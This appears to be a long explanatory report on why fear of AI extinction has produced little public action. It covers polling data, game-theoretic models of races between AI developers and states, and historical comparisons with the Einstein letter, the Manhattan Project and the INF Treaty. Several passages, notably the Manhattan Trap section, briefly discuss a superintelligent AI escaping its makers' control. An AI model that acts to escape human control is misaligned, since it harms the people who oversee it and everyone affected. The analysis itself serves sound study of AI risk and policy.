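The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives better evidence because its researchers interviewed mostly the same people twice. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly, from 42% to 39%, which may have been chance. Growing fear of AI therefore probably doesn't explain the increased opposition to data centres.

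The motives can still mix. William Lawrence, a cofounder of the climate group the Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to local fears about data centres. Common Dreams reports that he then cited the September warnings in calling for a pause on both building data centres and developing AI models. Pollsters could separate the motives by asking opponents whether they would accept a data centre that paid for its own power and used little water. Those who still refused would be more likely to be acting on a fear of AI.

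Another explanation for the inaction is that people may believe in a danger but rarely think about it, particularly if they expect it to affect others. In YouGov's April survey, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found a similar gap, with 40% seeing generative AI as very or extremely risky for society and 23% for themselves.

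People who think human extinction is likely but expect little effect on their own lives may be imagining a distant future, since extinction in their lifetimes would kill them too. Most of the polls give no time frame. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 200 years has much less reason to protest now than someone who expects it in five, even if both think protests work. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until AI affects their lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly.

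People also tend to worry more about other dangers from AI. While 18% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about the end of the human race, 63% of those asked about deepfakes were very concerned about them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

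Some people may also tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity without having thought much about it. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while 61% thought it was likely to keep improving without ever surpassing humans. So at least 24% called both outcomes likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. People who hold a belief this weakly may not act on it even if a remedy is available.

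Not every opinion about AI is so shallow. When Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, their answers about AI's future effect on the country correlated at 0.64, almost as consistent as their reports of how often they used AI (0.66). Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and beliefs about that may be less stable.

The polls therefore can't show that fatalism is the main reason for inaction. People who rarely think about the risk, or believe in it only weakly, wouldn't protest either, and the support for regulation counts against widespread fatalism. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, which makes most sense if they thought it could do more.

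### People convinced of the danger

Low salience and shallow belief can't easily explain the behaviour of people who have spent years thinking about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 was addressed to such people. Yudkowsky wrote that survival was unattainable and that they should instead help humanity die with more dignity, which he proposed to measure by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Using base 2, so that doubling the odds is worth one unit:

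*dignity gained = log₂(odds of survival afterwards ÷ odds of survival before)*

On Yudkowsky's measure, work that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% gains about one unit, and so does work that raises it from one in a million to two in a million. Going from 50% to 51% gains only about 0.06. In Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, an action that adds one chance in a million has almost no efficacy and should motivate almost nobody. People still earn credit for that action on Yudkowsky's measure, which gives them a reason to keep working after they have stopped expecting to succeed.

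Yudkowsky denied that dying with dignity meant accepting death, and also warned readers not to pretend that an unlikely plan would work just because the alternative was doom. Some readers thought the phrase would discourage people. One commenter, who writes as AI_WAIFU, replied that on an emotional level it amounted to giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, answered with a post called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an out is a card that could still save a losing player, and the player should play as if it will come. Ladish and Yudkowsky both wanted people to keep trying, but they disagreed about which way of describing a bad position would help.

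Nobody seems to have measured whether the post made readers give up. Yudkowsky's own organisation, MIRI, did not give up. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Reports about people's private lives are harder to interpret. Soares has stopped saving for retirement but campaigns full-time. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in the *Atlantic*, reported a similar attitude from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Hendrycks expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if people were still around. Someone may therefore stop saving because they expect to die or because they expect machines to make savings unnecessary, and neither reason implies that they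 have stopped trying to reduce the risk.

Some students have left university to work on AI safety. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had taken permanent leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both are examples of danger control, because the students gave up conventional plans to work on the danger itself.

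But these are a few anecdotes, and journalists can find people who join organisations much more easily than people who drop out and stay at home. Other students leave for different reasons. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, told *Forbes* that if AI was about to automate someone's career, each year at university used up part of the little time they had left to work. That is a reason to start work sooner, whether or not AI is dangerous.

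In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They present this as nearly certain, but the claim is conditional, so people can still avoid the outcome by not building superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares demand.

The book proposes an international treaty that would place the most powerful AI chips under joint monitoring. It suggests, as a possible limit, that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. Governments would also ban research into more powerful AI methods and, as a last resort, use force against a data centre that broke the rules. Readers who accept the threat therefore know what the book proposes, but they may doubt that the United States and China would agree to it or that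 inspectors could find every hidden chip.

Most readers have no power to sign a treaty, so the book also asks them to contact their political representatives and to protest. Its website invites people to pledge that they will march in Washington, DC, if 100,000 others make the same pledge. This directly addresses doubts about collective efficacy, because nobody has to march unless enough others have promised to come. The threshold also shows that the organisers think they need more than 300 times as many people as marched in London.

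## Why a developer who fears AI might build it faster

Some developers who fear superintelligence conclude that building it themselves is the safer choice, and simple arithmetic shows when that follows.

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if a rival builds superintelligence first and at 10% if she does, because she would be more careful. If the rival is certain to build it and joining gives her an even chance of building it first, joining lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. But competition may make both companies hurry. If that adds five percentage points to both figures, joining gives a risk of 20%, the same as staying out. And if the rival had only a 50% chance of building it without a race, staying out would give a risk of just 10%.

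| What the developer believes | Risk if she stays out | Risk if she joins |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will certainly build it, and a race adds no danger | 20% | 15% |
| The rival will certainly build it, and a race adds 5 points | 20% | 20% |
| The rival has a 50% chance of building it, but will certainly do so if she joins | 10% | 15%, or 20% if a race adds 5 points |

If a race adds no danger but makes the rival certain to build, she should join only if she thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to build without her. Doubling the risks she fears, to 40% and 20%, leaves that threshold unchanged. Her decision therefore depends more on whether she thinks the technology is inevitable than on how much she fears it. If she is sure that the rival will build it, greater fear even strengthens the case for joining, because the five points of risk that racing adds matter less beside a risk of 40%.

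She must also believe that she would be safer than her rival. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, so on their view she would gain nothing by joining the race. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that AI would almost certainly be built and that he would prefer someone other than Google to build it first. Rivals can easily think this way about each other. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both will join the race and at least one will be wrong.

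### Racing to the precipice

The example treats each company's carefulness as fixed, but competitors can choose to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

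A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster if it wins, which happens about half the time, so the cost is about 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut and its rival does the same. They continue until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which for *n* teams happens at:

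*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Here it gives 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Similar formulas cover teams that know more about their capabilities. With *μ* still at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
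| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster because each team has more to lose if a rival wins. Adding teams also raises the risk. Each team is then less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, but cutting corners on safety improves its chances of winning as much as before.

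Information can raise the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without being overtaken. If everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because above that the second team would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. But with an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

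In the model, somebody will build the AI, and no team can stay out or persuade the others to stop. Teams race because they dread a rival's victory, and with an enmity of 1, they consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out the possibility that a disaster is far worse than any other outcome. If a warning convinced teams that extinction would be far worse than losing, the effect would be like reducing enmity, and they would take more precautions.

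### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common argument that we should race to build AI because others will if we don't, and that would be worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 others do is meant for people in a similar position.

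Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated when one game becomes the other. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins only with probability *x*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

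*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, they are in an assurance game. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the left-hand side is 2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | Cost of 1 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | −1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 1 |

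If the expected harm from racing is 1, a country should accelerate whatever its rival does, but if the harm is 5, it should hold back as long as its rival does. A shared belief that racing could cause extinction can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if both countries remain entirely selfish. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that adding existential risks to a model of US–Chinese competition could create conditions for cooperation.

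But if the rival accelerates, the country still gains 2 by accelerating too, even if the loss is 1,000, because it would suffer that loss either way. With these payoffs, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than 2 ÷ *c*, where *c* is the loss. That threshold is 40% for a loss of 5 and 2% for a loss of 100. Greater fear lowers the threshold, but no amount of fear will make the country hold back if it is certain that its rival will race.

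*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion from the same cancellation, that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that once a market has enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

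Her coauthor Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could also explain why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on AI. Shared rules would let each firm be more careful without falling behind.

By this reasoning, taking part is harmless only if the firm's entry adds little to the danger. A large developer that enters may make its rivals hurry, as in the example where joining added five points. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors' own model supports this concern. In it, extra firms make the race riskier, and a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too.

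### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing a bad idea, for three reasons:

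- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished.
- A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn to control it.
- The few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own country's democracy.

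*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on this argument and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than racing. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to 50%.

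In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it thought China had only a 5% chance of building one, it would hold back, even though its own system would be just as dangerous.

One objection is that the two sides may disagree about the risk. In the example based on the RAND model, suppose one country puts the harm from racing at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does, and if the more worried one realises this, it will accelerate too. A warning that persuades only one country may therefore leave that country racing reluctantly. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and acknowledge that different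 perceptions could change the result.

Restraint may also be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman think other countries could easily detect the enormous data centres that superintelligence would need, but they admit that detection would be harder if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread the work across many sites. Inspections can also expose military secrets, which has made arms-control treaties rare. Katzke and Futerman think states would still accept some exposure to avoid such a dangerous race.

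Finally, a developer may profit without finishing first. A good prize for second place makes restraint easier, because losing matters less. In the RAND example, raising the loser's payoff from 2 to 8 cuts the gain from accelerating alone, before any cost, from 2 to 0.5, so even a cost of 1 would create an assurance game. But profits along the way can keep a race going. Abraham and colleagues model a race over many rounds, in which countries earn returns until someone builds artificial general intelligence. If each round has a 10% chance of ending this way and racing has a cost of 5, an extra return of just over 0.33 per round makes accelerating worthwhile, even against a rival that holds back. A company could therefore race because its products sell well, even if it thought the final prize was not worth the danger.

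### When rivals can slow down together

Greater fear can sometimes stop a state from racing even if its rival continues. In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses removes that risk but is less likely to win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

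| Harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times as large | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as large | Assurance game |
| More than about 8.9 times as large | Both pause, whatever the other does |

Unlike in the RAND model, only the winner's precautions matter here. A cautious state can still win, and if it does, it prevents the catastrophe. "Pausing" therefore means working slowly and safely, since a state that stopped completely would have no chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising and that this makes a moratorium more plausible. However, much of their evidence consists of polls and open letters, which reflect the views of citizens and researchers more than those of governments.

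People may also respond less to the size of a danger than such models assume. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players did not make unsafe choices significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Players endangered only themselves, so a shared cost cancelling out can't explain this.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

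In one of Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate examples, two companies that are level each get a long-term payoff of 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and about 0.345 if both race. But a company slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down gets 0.345 by racing and only 0.340 by slowing down for a while, so it races, although both companies could do better by slowing down together. The companies in this example care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else, so a founder's sincere fear would favour caution here.

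Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can be dangerous comes from a different setup, in which teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice. Without secrecy, the companies in this model can see whether a rival has broken an understanding and respond.

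A company may also suspect that its rival would never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if both companies think this is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other more, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and with a great deal of trust, an endless race becomes very unlikely. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

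At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," as quoted by Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their answers suggest an assurance game, in which each would stop if he trusted the others to stop. But nobody was offering them such a pause, and an executive who intended to race regardless of what his rivals did could have given the same answer.

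## Nuclear warnings in 1939 and 1983

Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons came before the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A television film about nuclear war and the first detailed study of nuclear winter, both released in 1983, came before one of the most successful arms-control treaties, which abolished a whole class of missiles. Popular accounts probably give the 1939 and 1983 warnings too much credit for what followed.

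### The letter to Roosevelt

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. In early 1939, German scientists announced the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and Szilard began to fear a German atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he first planned to keep Germany from buying uranium mined in the Belgian Congo, and he approached Einstein because Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, then recommended writing to the president as well.

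The 1939 letter that Szilard drafted and Einstein signed said a chain reaction was almost certain in the immediate future, but an extremely powerful bomb was only "conceivable" (Carnegie Endowment, *Einstein's Nuclear Warning*, 2005). It said such a bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. It also said Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It did not mention any danger to humanity as a whole.

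Einstein's 1939 letter suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and speed up experiments, if necessary with money from private donors. The letter didn't ask for a bomb, but it did ask for faster research, so the programme that followed was not a case of a warning backfiring.

Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October. The president said the aim was to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up" and told an aide that this required action. But the Uranium Committee he set up began with only $6,000 for research. The Library of Congress (2020) reports that by November the committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments.

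### What turned research into a bomb programme

The museum has "no doubt" that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was vital, but the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that the outcome would not have been very different without it. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941, the Uranium Committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. If that conclusion had stood, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

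British scientists were more optimistic about building a bomb. In spring 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, took a few days to work out how one could function. Britain's MAUD Committee, the counterpart of the Uranium Committee, later concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The physicist Mark Oliphant took this message to the United States in 1941. It persuaded Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and he and others took the work away from the Uranium Committee.

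| Date | United States and Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee | The army takes over a group of scientists studying uranium |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls explain how a bomb could work | Nobody produces an equivalent |
| Late 1941 | Roosevelt approves a larger programme after the British findings | The army receives orders to stop research that will not help in the war |
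| June 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production | Albert Speer, the munitions minister, concludes that pursuing a bomb would be futile |

Roosevelt knew about the threat for two years before he acted on a large scale, which he did once his advisers believed that a bomb could work. This fits the hypothesis that people who feel threatened take whatever action seems open to them. But the threat also seemed greater by then. The British findings suggested that a bomb would be easier to build than expected, for Germany as well as America, and Germany had conquered France and invaded the Soviet Union.

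The government also helped make the letter famous. Wellerstein notes that officials slipped it into many early copies of the government's report on the bomb. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so his support made the decision to build the bomb easier to defend.

### The German programme

In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler's Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. It spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible, though very unlikely, if a major effort had begun by about mid-1940.

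The historian Mark Walker agrees that the Nazi state made no industrial effort to build a bomb, but thinks its scientists made as much progress as they could with the resources they had. He therefore thinks that whether they tried to build one depends on what "try" means. Germany was not close to having a bomb on either account.

The Allies had some clues suggesting that German research was small-scale. Peierls studied German physics journals in the first years of the war and found the results "reassuring", because leading physicists were still publishing on other subjects. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says that by summer 1942 the British also knew that heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors, was going from Norway to only two addresses in Germany, but did not tell the Americans. These clues couldn't rule out a secret project elsewhere. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who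 directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, read a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception.

Better evidence about Germany's bomb program came after the invasion of Europe, when a team of American scientists and soldiers called the Alsos Mission followed the advancing armies to seize German laboratories and question physicists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had determined by November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

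### Why the work continued

The Manhattan Project did not slow down, although the first atomic test was still eight months away. In *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs*, a review of a book by Vince Houghton, McDonnell (2020) writes that only the justification changed, as the possibility of a hostile Soviet Union replaced the fear of Germany. Popp and colleagues point to the money and effort already spent and the continuing war with Japan.

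Some leaders had earlier considered targets outside Germany. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that senior planners had assumed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Scientists who worked on the bomb out of fear of Germany may therefore have misunderstood how their superiors planned to use it.

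The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, his later account of the decision, he wrote that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory and that his work lost its purpose once the Germans abandoned their project. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

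Rotblat asked colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany why they stayed on the project. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, fear of a rival helped start the project, but the project could continue without that fear.

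Rotblat's departure may have had other causes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British pushed him out. They were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Rotblat cautioned that he had left personal matters out of his story.

### The Franck Report

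In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) of a nuclear arms race. They wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so quickly. They now expected the race to begin no later than the morning after America first revealed its weapon, though other countries might need three or four years to overcome its head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

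Franck and colleagues thought a lack of trust was the only obstacle to an agreement to prevent nuclear war. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of other countries, then offering to renounce it under international supervision. They also argued that officials who thought an arms race was inevitable should want to delay it and keep the bomb secret for longer, so that America could extend its lead.

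The Franck Report's warning offered a specific action to people with the power to take it, but they did not. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), when James Franck brought the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. He also thought that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war could bring. Stimson may never have read the report, so its failure is little evidence of how he would have weighed the benefits of an agreement against those of military use.

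### *The Day After* and nuclear winter

By 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them. On 20 November that year, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) quotes the author David Craig as saying that the Defense Department would help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviets had caused the attack, a condition the film-makers refused.

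*The Day After* presented nuclear war itself as the danger, whereas Einstein's letter had named an enemy, but the film left viewers to choose a remedy. According to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, Secretary of State George Shultz argued in the discussion after the broadcast that America needed nuclear weapons to protect itself.

Scientists were also warning of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had drawn attention to the smoke in 1982. In *Science* in December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that a large nuclear war could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. A companion article said that human extinction could not be ruled out. Later models produced milder cooling, and in 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen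 Schneider argued that extinction was very unlikely.

### What viewers thought afterwards

More than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, according to Crossen, Smith and colleagues' *Before and after the day after* (1986), or more than 100 million, according to Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018). Crossen and colleagues surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. Many people had expected a significant shift in attitudes, and the researchers described their results as "unexpected" in the paper's subtitle.

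Polls generally gave the impression that the film had changed few opinions, but Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) disputed this in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. Someone's answers to either question could change even if their views on missiles stayed the same.

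Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would become less willing to work against nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. This resembles the fear control that Kim Witte later described. But Steyaert tested only 63 students, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the average fear appeal's.

Powell found in a master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film and the nuclear winter studies appeared in late 1983. Those warnings therefore did not begin a rise in public fear either.

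### Reagan, Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, before it aired, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) credits the events of autumn 1983, including the film, with "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984. But the film's effect is hard to isolate, because he had also received a sobering briefing on America's nuclear war plans that autumn, and a NATO exercise in November had alarmed Soviet leaders.

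His policy on medium-range missiles in Europe also predates the film. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up these missiles. After seeing the film, he went ahead and deployed new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks three days after the broadcast.

Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to Soviet leader in March 1985 explains the timing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty better than the warnings do. Reagan had been just as exposed to the warnings in 1984, when there was no prospect of a treaty. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms, and he could bargain for the removal of American missiles from Europe. He met Reagan in November 1985, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that a deal on intermediate-range missiles be tied to limits on American missile defence. He and Reagan signed the treaty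 on 8 December 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

The warnings may have influenced Gorbachev too. In an interview in 2000, he called the knowledge of nuclear winter "a great stimulus to us" to act. He said this long after the treaty, and it does not show that he would have refused it without the warnings. Still, his role and the warnings are not entirely separate explanations for the treaty.

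### Whom each audience could bargain with

In 1939 Roosevelt had no realistic prospect of an agreement with Hitler and could not have checked whether Germany was keeping one. American restraint would not have protected anyone from a German bomb. Szilard's plan to cut off Germany's uranium might have reduced the danger, but only if Belgium cooperated and Germany had no other supply.

Reagan knew whom to negotiate with, and the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear weapons since 1969. Their missiles were large enough for each side to count, and the INF Treaty let inspectors watch their destruction. By 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 of them. Cheating would also have given a country less of an advantage than in 1939. Both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have given either one the monopoly that Szilard feared.

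This supports the idea that people are more likely to choose restraint when they think it can work. But having a willing partner mattered as much as having weapons that could be counted, since the missiles were just as easy to count when the talks collapsed in 1983.

### Comparisons with AI

Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that people who fear a rival should first check that the rival is racing. He draws this lesson from the original Manhattan Project, which advocates of an AI Manhattan Project cite as proof of what a government can build under pressure. His other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A 1961 estimate was four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. Governments could look for similar evidence of whether a rival is racing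 to build AI, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

Belfield overstates the 1939 case by describing Einstein's letter as a call for a Manhattan Project. One commenter on the essay thought the scientists were right to act given what they knew, since a Nazi monopoly was possible. Another noted that Belfield's conclusions did not reflect examples of underestimated rivals, such as the Soviet bomb, which arrived years earlier than Americans expected. A third mentioned a possible example of a warning that backfired, the claim that Japan began its biological weapons programme because Western warnings and calls for a ban led the Japanese to assume that the West had such weapons.

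Checking whether a rival exists is also less useful when several AI companies openly compete. They know that their rivals are building more powerful systems, but it is harder to know whether those rivals would stop if others did.

The comparison with the bomb is even weaker if superintelligence could also threaten its own makers, as Katzke and Futerman warn. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published on worldspiritsockpuppet, compares the AI race to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

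The INF Treaty is an imperfect model for AI. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up, but a developer can copy a trained AI system in secret, so an agreement might have to limit large data centres instead. It would also have to take effect before anyone had built a superintelligence, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev gave up missiles that their countries had held for years without using.

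## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: companies founded out of concern about AI

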